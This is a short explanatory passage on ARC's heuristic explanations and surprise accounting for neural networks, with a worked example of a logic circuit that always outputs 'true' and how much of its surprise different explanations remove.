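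ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that unexplained parts are unrelated until someone finds a pattern. For the networks that pick the largest number, these explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But an estimate can be too high. If a network contains a rare harmful behaviour that nobody has found, assuming there is no further pattern could hide it. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for patterns would make the estimates reliable.

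To judge such explanations without a proof, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits: the coincidences in the explanation and how unlikely the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight on-off inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, its 256 "true" outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit but lowers the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other brings the total to 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. Only the second explanation is a proof, but the first still removes more than half of the surprise.
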